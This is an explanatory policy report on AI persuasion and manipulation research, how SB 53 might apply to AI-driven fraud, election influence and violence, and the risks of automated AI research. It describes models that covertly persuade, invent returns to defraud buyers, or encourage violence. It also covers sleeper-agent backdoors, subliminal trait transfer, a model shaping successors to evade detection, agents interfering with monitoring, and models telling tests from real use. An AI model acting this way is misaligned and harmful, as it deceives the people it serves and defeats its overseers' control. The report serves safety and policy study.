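Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophy paper, rejects what it describes as the most influential account, which treats manipulation as trickery. On that account, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a more practical definition for testing AI models, in which manipulation deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and a person's autonomy. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny.

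Manipulation does not require lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) among manipulative tactics. A companion chatbot that reproached its user whenever he mentioned cancelling his subscription would be manipulating him, even if everything it said were true.

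Fraud is narrower than manipulation. In California, theft by false pretense requires a false statement, an intent to defraud, and a victim who hands over property because of the statement. Misinformation is false information, and people who spread it often believe it. Manipulation is harder to distinguish from ordinary politics, because campaign advertisements routinely leave out whatever would weaken their case. A legislator who wants to regulate manipulation has to define it in a way that excludes ordinary campaigning.

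### How persuasive AI is

Most experiments measure persuasion without distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate forms. They show how far an AI model can move people's opinions, which is the ability a manipulator would exploit.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of experiments on AI persuasion. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The team gathered 76,977 responses, using 19 models and 707 political issues. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

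A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and at least a third of the chat's effect remained a month later. Tailoring, by giving the model information about the user, added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages, but it found none for interactive ones either.

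Training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect than tailoring. The British team built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would move the user most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the persuasiveness of open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training Llama-3.1-8B took less than 1% of the computing power at which SB 53 begins to apply, so it is not a frontier model. Adding manipulation to the harm categories would therefore not cover someone who used a model like this.

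*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025) tested support for candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the increase remained after a month. It puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

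The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots moved these participants about 10 points towards a candidate they had not favoured. But in the American experiment, few people changed how they planned to vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

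*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with members of the public, professional canvassers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI was more persuasive than every group, including the coached debaters.

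| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

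A model's effect on people's opinions, however, may not predict its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions after a conversation that lasted seven minutes on average. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A developer that tested only for changes of opinion could therefore miss a model's ability to get people to act.

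### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 British experiments, telling a model to fill its replies with facts made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But with this instruction, only 62% of claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. About 30% of claims were inaccurate under the combination of settings that the team estimated to be most persuasive, compared with 16% on average.

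The falsehoods may be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News that a chatbot that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones. Lin's team had told its chatbots to stick to the facts, yet those promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

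Audiences are poor at noticing false claims. In the study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether listeners felt lied to. A developer might sincerely instruct its model to be honest and still release a model that misleads people, so a law that covered only intentional deception would miss much of the problem.

### Does this work outside a survey?

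Sceptics point out that researchers pay people to have these conversations, while a real campaign has to find an audience first. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in two survey experiments with 10,417 people that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI. Of the 8,253 users who saw a version offering $1 for a chat, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

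They estimated that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional advertising. The comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that video advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The median expert they surveyed estimated that videos keep 14%, which would lower the cost of a vote won by advertising to about $7.

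The best evidence on covert persuasion is a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). It tested what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to push a political view. Something similar happened in public in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations.

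Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. In a ballot on the question, the first shift would have been worth about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the second about 21 points.

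One reason was that basic income rarely came up. Four in ten users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged economic conversations. But users who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded, so exposure does not explain everything. Some people also noticed the attempt to persuade them, and the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

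The effects also fade. When the British researchers contacted their participants again five to ten months after the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect fears about AI persuasion to exceed its actual effects, because most people will continue to consume little political news.

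Each of these points has a good reply. A campaign only needs an effect to last until polling day, and 1 point may be enough in a close election. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and deliberately kept the covert argument mild. But they also chose a subject on which opinion should be easy to move, so the effect on a presidential vote might be even smaller. Their data on exposure support the sceptics for now, since only about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

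Two other routes to mass influence are less well tested. One is a network of AI-run accounts posing as ordinary people, which might work by making an opinion look popular instead of arguing for it. *War on Minds* (2026), from the Soufan Center, a security research group, describes states and other groups using AI to mass-produce content and automated bots to spread it, but heavy use doesn't prove that these methods change minds. The other route is an AI companion that someone confides in for years. In the field experiment, covert persuasion worked somewhat better on people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the experiment lasted only 12 weeks.

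### A $1.2 billion fraud

Fraud is the form of manipulation most likely to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to sell investments and checks only the sales figures. The model learns to invent returns because that sells the most. Over 24 weeks, it takes an average of $30,000 each from 40,000 people, or $1.2 billion in total.

A human who did this would probably be guilty of theft by false pretense, and the legal test is what the conduct would amount to if a human had committed it. That test seems meant to avoid disputes about a machine's state of mind, such as a possible argument by the company that the model had no intent to defraud. Looking at a sales total is hardly "meaningful human oversight", and the loss exceeds the harm threshold by $200 million. The dispute is therefore over whether the losses count as a single incident, as with the swindle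 of 100,000 people.

California's theft law offers some support for treating the whole scheme as one incident, since it lets prosecutors add together related thefts from several victims if they arose from one intention, one general impulse and one plan. The developer would reply that legislators wrote that rule into the theft law and left it out of SB 53. It could also cite *People v. Whitmer* (2014), in which the California Supreme Court held that separate thefts within one scheme can be separate crimes. Neither rule governs the meaning of "incident" in SB 53, so a court could rule either way.

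The outcome depends on what counts as one incident. The largest loss is around $30,000 if each victim is a separate incident, and $50 million if each week is. Only the campaign as a whole exceeds $1 billion. The state's argument for treating it as one incident is strongest if the model gave everyone the same false story, and weaker if many copies of the model, working for different businesses, gave different ones.

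Even on the state's reading, the running total would not pass $1 billion until the 21st week. Until then, the developer would have no duty to report the fraud as a catastrophic risk that had materialised, and by that point most of the victims would have paid. The duty to assess foreseeable risks applies much earlier, but when a developer writes its frontier AI framework, it has to decide what counts as an incident. If it chooses the narrow meaning, it will leave out mass-market fraud, and a court might never review that choice.

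The category also excludes conduct that people supervise. If a criminal gang used the same model to find victims, approved each script and took the same $1.2 billion, the fraud would fall outside the category. Many of the most obvious uses of AI in fraud would therefore not count, however much money was lost.

### A two-point shift in a national vote

Suppose an AI-run campaign raises one candidate's share of 150 million votes from 49% to 51%. It has changed the votes of 3 million people and the result of the election.

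The experiments suggest that this would be difficult but not absurd. At Chen and colleagues' estimates for a chatbot, 3 million votes would cost $144 million to $222 million, but their advertisements would deliver less than 2% of those votes. If an open conversation shifted opinion by 21 points, as in the basic income experiment, the campaign would need to talk to about one voter in ten shortly before polling day. Opinions about presidential candidates are much harder to move, so the campaign would need to reach far more voters than that. A company that already runs a popular chatbot or social network would be the most likely to reach so many people.

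The result is the same as in the smaller case of the false rumours about polling stations. The campaign has killed nobody and taken no property, and the conduct is not on the list. Who runs the campaign makes little difference. If the developer orders the model to favour a candidate, the model is under the developer's control. If the model starts the campaign against its developer's instructions, it has arguably evaded control, which is a listed form of conduct, but the harm threshold still excludes the case.

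A lawyer might look for a later property loss. Share prices could fall after the result, but a separate clause in each law excludes lost equity value from property loss. The new government might adopt policies that cost companies billions of dollars, but those losses would come from later decisions by elected officials, and a court would be unlikely to trace them to a single incident involving the model.

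The duty to report models that deceive their developers also does not cover a model that deceives the public. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess.

### When manipulation leads to violence

Manipulation that leads to deaths can fall under the laws, but only in some circumstances. Suppose a chatbot, with nobody at the company watching, spends months encouraging a user to bomb a concert, and he does, killing 60 people. The attack is a single incident that meets the casualty threshold. The remaining question is whether the chatbot's part in it matches a listed crime.

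It might, because California law treats someone who advises and encourages a murder as guilty of that murder, even if that person was not present. A human who had deliberately written the chatbot's messages could therefore be guilty of murder, and SB 53 applies the same test to the model's conduct. The developer could argue that the model was under human supervision because the bomber took part in the conversation. That argument seems weak, because a person does not supervise whoever is manipulating him. It would be harder to prove that the chatbot's messages were equivalent to intentional encouragement. If an extremist group had been directing the chatbot, the case would fall outside this category.

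The single-incident requirement excludes deaths spread over time. Families have already sued Character Technologies and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in their chatbots. If 60 users of the same companion chatbot killed themselves over two years after it encouraged them to, each death would be a separate incident. California also treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder. A developer might still have to report a death if it resulted from "loss of control" of the model, since one injury is enough under that clause. But SB 53 does not define loss of control, and a chatbot that gives a terrible answer is not clearly out of control.

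### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what legislators can do about political manipulation. It does not protect fraud, so a law against swindling people raises few constitutional problems. Political speech receives the strongest protection, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. States have more room to punish lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Court said it did not doubt that a state could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A ban on false messages about polling stations would therefore be much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a ban on false messages about a candidate's health.

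California learned this from *Kohls v. Bonta*. In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, video or audio. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content with malice around an election. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued the day Newsom signed the laws.

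In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839. The state could restrict speech because of its content only by narrowly tailored means, and he concluded that this law was far too broad. He pointed to less restrictive remedies, including defamation suits and answering false speech with more speech. The law allowed labelled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025, Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

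A ban on AI models that manipulate voters would face much the same objections as AB 2839. The state might argue that a chatbot's words are not speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were at that early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. But the argument would be weaker against a campaign that used a chatbot to deliver its own message, and users also have a right to receive information.

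A duty to assess manipulation and disclose the results would probably fare better because it would not restrict speech, but it would still compel a company to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but the federal appeals court that covers California has twice blocked requirements that went beyond such facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement for social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, reasoning that the state was forcing them to take positions on contested political subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement for online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments were to be confidential, so sending reports on manipulation privately to the Office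 of Emergency Services would not necessarily protect a similar duty from being blocked.

A requirement to assess which of a model's political statements are misleading would invite the same challenge as the law in *X Corp.* Legislators could instead ask for measurements, such as how far the model moves opinion on a balanced set of issues, what share of its factual claims are wrong, and whether the developer has instructed or trained it to favour a side. The experiments show that researchers can already measure the first two. Velez and colleagues argue that independent auditors could detect covert persuasion by watching for changes in a chatbot's answers to the same prompts.

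Disclosures to users may also help, depending on their wording. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human, so a label that only identifies the speaker as AI may achieve little. A warning that chatbots may be instructed to persuade, and may give biased or selective information, appears more useful. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such warnings in two studies with 3,208 participants in total and found that they offered some protection. A short factual warning would also be easier to defend in court than a label that fills the screen.

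## What risks arise when AI automates AI research?

AI research done by AI is dangerous mainly because of what it might lead to, unlike fraud or a stolen election, which is a harm in itself. New models could inherit flaws that nobody notices, and progress could become too fast for the people responsible for overseeing it. Models might gain dangerous abilities before defences against them exist, and one company might gain a large lead over all the others. How seriously to take these possibilities depends on how much of the research AI already does and whether each improvement speeds up the next.

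### Assistance, automation and self-improvement

AI research becomes automated when AI systems do most of the work. They propose experiments, write and run the code, interpret the results and choose what to try next. People may still set the goals and approve the most expensive training runs. A researcher who only asks a model to fix a bug or draft some code is still doing the research, though faster than without the model.

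In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build successors that are better at AI research, and those successors build still better ones, with little or no human input. A company could automate nearly all its research and get little of this effect if good ideas became harder to find as quickly as its AI researchers improved. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes this point in its study of automated research and warns that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

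Small versions of the loop already exist. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had found a way to speed up one of the main calculations in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Such gains would have to recur many times, and grow, before they resembled recursive self-improvement.

### A simple model of the loop

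The simplest model estimates how much AI could improve through better software alone, with the number of computer chips held fixed. "Software" here means the algorithms, training methods and data that make up an AI system. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much AI research.

Economists who study innovation often assume that ideas get harder to find. The model represents this with a number, *r*. Each time the total research effort ever spent on AI software doubles, the software's capability doubles *r* times.

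Doubling capability requires multiplying total effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI supplies all the effort, it supplies effort twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

Suppose *r* is 1.2. Each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but the work goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 11% less time. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times the effort and takes about 35% longer, even at twice the speed. The dividing line is 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

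These differences build up quickly. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months.

| Value of *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 35% longer | About 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | About 11% shorter | About 3 years |

Taken literally, the model with *r* at 1.2 gives infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years. That is impossible, so the model must break down as software approaches the best its hardware allows. The model is more useful for showing whether progress would speed up at first than for predicting where it would end.

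### Estimates of r, and the limits of computing power

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson framed the question this way in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They compared past gains in software efficiency with the growth of research effort and concluded that the evidence leaned towards a value above 1. In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top it would take about 40% less time, so the estimate allows for progress that slows down as well as a software intelligence explosion.

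Their fuller model also includes an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel. Using this model, they estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

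In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimate *r* at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. None of these figures comes from a period when AI did most of the research.

Limited computing power is the main reason to doubt that the loop would keep accelerating. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing AI ideas takes many chips. Suppose that computing power matters as much as labour and that the supply of chips stays fixed. Doubling AI labour then multiplies the rate of useful research by only the square root of two, a 41% increase. With *r* at 1.2, the next doubling still needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last, so it takes 26% longer instead of 11% less time, and progress slows down.

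The usual reply, that better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments, holds for small experiments but not for tests on models as large as the best current ones, because those models keep growing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. They found that it could do so easily when they counted all experiments alike, but hardly at all when they allowed for the growing size of leading models. The answer depends on how often small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, which nobody outside the companies knows.

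Companies keep buying chips, so progress is faster than in a model that assumes fixed hardware. Some delays would remain because a training run takes weeks or months. IFP adds that data may run short, or that gains in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June 2026, the company's coding agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

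In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the agents succeed unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

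These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed between March and October. Researchers could have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would exaggerate the improvement, or begun to hand over harder ones, which would hide some of it. The company's September data also show that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced. OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development", as quoted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

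OpenAI's researchers value the agents, though. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Research output may not have grown as much, because coding is only part of the job and an agent may write longer programs than a person would. Kwa (2026) makes assumptions about both and concludes that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. Other staff at METR, the nonprofit evaluator where he works, disagree.

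AI now does well at some tasks that require judgement as well as coding. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had about the same time, five to seven days. The experiment covered a single problem with a measurable score, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can choose which problems are worth working on.

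### Whether AI progress has sped up

A company can automate much of its research without improving its models any faster if something else limits progress. METR looked directly for faster improvement at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

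METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

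Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that such a doubling would imply a much larger change in the researchers' own speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument uses "effective compute", which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the computing power an older model's algorithms would have needed to match a newer model. Doubling both the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms quadruples effective compute.

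Progress therefore comes from both software and computing power, and AI researchers speed up only the software. If half of earlier progress came from software and computing power kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to triple for total progress to double. If software's share was two thirds, it would have to grow two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. She then assumes, as in the objection about computing power, that labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Because new ideas get harder to find, the requirement rises further, to perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

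The agreement between Cotra's ten and the staff's twelve is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR has found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence.

The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to IFP, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had seen no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump at Anthropic's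 Mythos, but that unreleased models make this reading untenable.

AI progress can also speed up without automation. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023, and linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. A new training method invented by people can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured.

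Outsiders cannot easily judge METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help competitors. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than a company's description of itself, but readers have to take part of it on trust for now.

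Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of research is a warning sign if AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of a report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

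### Flaws passed on to successors

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to choose the training data for its next model. The agent's training rewarded answers that pleased the people grading them, so it slightly favours flattery over accuracy, including in the data it chooses. The next model flatters a little more. It then helps write its successor's tests, which may not check for flattery. Nobody intended this, and a person who compared one model with the next might not see the difference.

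Models can pass on traits to other models through data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made one model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too, though the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the numbers. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or nearly the same base model, so it would matter less to a company that builds each generation of models from scratch.

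A hidden behaviour may also survive attempts to remove it. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In both experiments, people planted the trait deliberately, so neither shows that a model would choose to pass its goals on to later models.

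More worryingly, a model might deliberately shape its successors to share aims that its developer would reject. To do this, it would need access to the training process and a way to avoid detection. Automated research provides the access, and OpenAI's internal agents have already interfered with the company's monitoring. Detection is also getting harder, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. These facts make the scenario possible, but they are not evidence that any model has long-term plans for its successors.

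### Progress faster than people can review

At 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking the agents would have to review more than 12 hours of their work per hour. In practice, people check samples or have other models do the checking. These methods can work well for code that either runs or fails, but they work less well for judgements such as whether a new training method makes a model more deceptive.

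Review also falls behind if it takes a fixed amount of time. If a safety assessment takes three months and the pace of progress has doubled, then by the end of the assessment the company's newest model will be ahead of the assessed one by what used to be six months of progress. Faster progress also means more generations of models in the same period, and so more chances to miss a flaw. If each generation introduced one serious flaw and reviewers caught 95% of them, they would have a 40% chance of missing at least one in ten generations, which might take five years at one pace and one year at another.

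If OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only from the victim, as the state alleges, the attack supports this concern better than any forecast, because the company had the staff and the motive to watch its agents closely. OpenAI now says it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities and doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

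Human reviewers can catch up if a company is willing to pause. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. However, a company that pauses falls further behind when its rivals are moving quickly, so faster AI research makes pauses both more necessary and more difficult.

Measuring the models takes longer too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In its May review, METR had said that Anthropic's argument overlooked that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. A company that waits for full automation before tightening its reviews could therefore tighten them too late.

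### Dangerous capabilities before safeguards

Automated research could also bring forward dangers that would have come anyway. Suppose that, at the present pace, AI would become able to design a new kind of cyberattack three years from now, and that defenders need two years to prepare. They would be ready a year early. If progress doubled in speed, the attack would become possible after 18 months, six months before the defenders were ready.

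IFP considers this risk most serious where attack is easier than defence. It cites research in which available models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. AI might speed up vaccine design, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time. Software fixes are quicker to build, but hospitals and power companies often take months to install them. Of the routes to harm, this one leads most directly to the kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists.

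A model can develop a dangerous capability during training, before the company has decided how to contain it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities, the company's term for the most dangerous level. It moved work on the model into more secure environments, and the computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI's safeguards worked in that the company noticed the danger and responded, but its overall research hardly slowed.

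There is strong evidence that AI has dangerous abilities, but weaker evidence that automating AI research brings them sooner. Epoch AI finds a steady trend in public models, while METR estimates a doubling inside Anthropic. These findings imply very different amounts of time for defenders.

### One developer's lead

A company's six-month lead over its closest rival could grow into a much larger gap in capability. In the simple model, if two companies follow the same path six months apart and the first doubling of capability takes six months, the leader's software is twice as good as its rival's when it completes that doubling. By the leader's tenth doubling, its software is about six times as good as its rival's if *r* is 1.2, but only about 4% better if *r* is 0.7. Whether a small lead becomes decisive therefore depends on *r*, the same uncertain number that the explosion depends on.

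The leading AI company could also keep its best models for internal use, because they would help it more by doing research than by being sold, and rivals could not study or copy them. IFP worries that a growing gap between internal and public models could give one company great economic power, or a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. How the company could use that power politically is a separate question, which would arise after it gained the lead.

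Several things make a decisive lead harder to gain. Employees change jobs and take ideas with them, published research spreads, and a rival can train its model on the outputs of a better one. Rivals can also automate their own research, as OpenAI is doing. The leader can't copy its chips the way it copies its software. METR's figure is 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. The difference may mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks. IFP calls the risk speculative, and no company has yet turned automated research into a lead that others could not close.

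### Automated safety research

The same systems could help make AI safer. OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because an automated AI researcher could study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The company also expects such systems to help secure critical infrastructure, defend against dangerous agents, and make advanced AI cheaper for everyone. If AI can do ten years of safety research in one year, rapid progress might be less dangerous than the same progress spread over a decade with few people working on safety.

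The experiment in which Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers is the most direct evidence for this hope, since the problem came from AI safety. But the problem also had a score that the models could use to see whether they were improving, and many of the most important safety questions have no such score. If an automated researcher reports that a new model has no hidden goals, someone has to judge whether its argument is right, which would bring back the problem of human review where mistakes matter most. A flawed researcher might produce a convincing argument that is wrong.

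Companies also have to choose to use their agents this way. OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. The company attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face.

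## Does SB 53's duty to assess internal use reach automated AI research?

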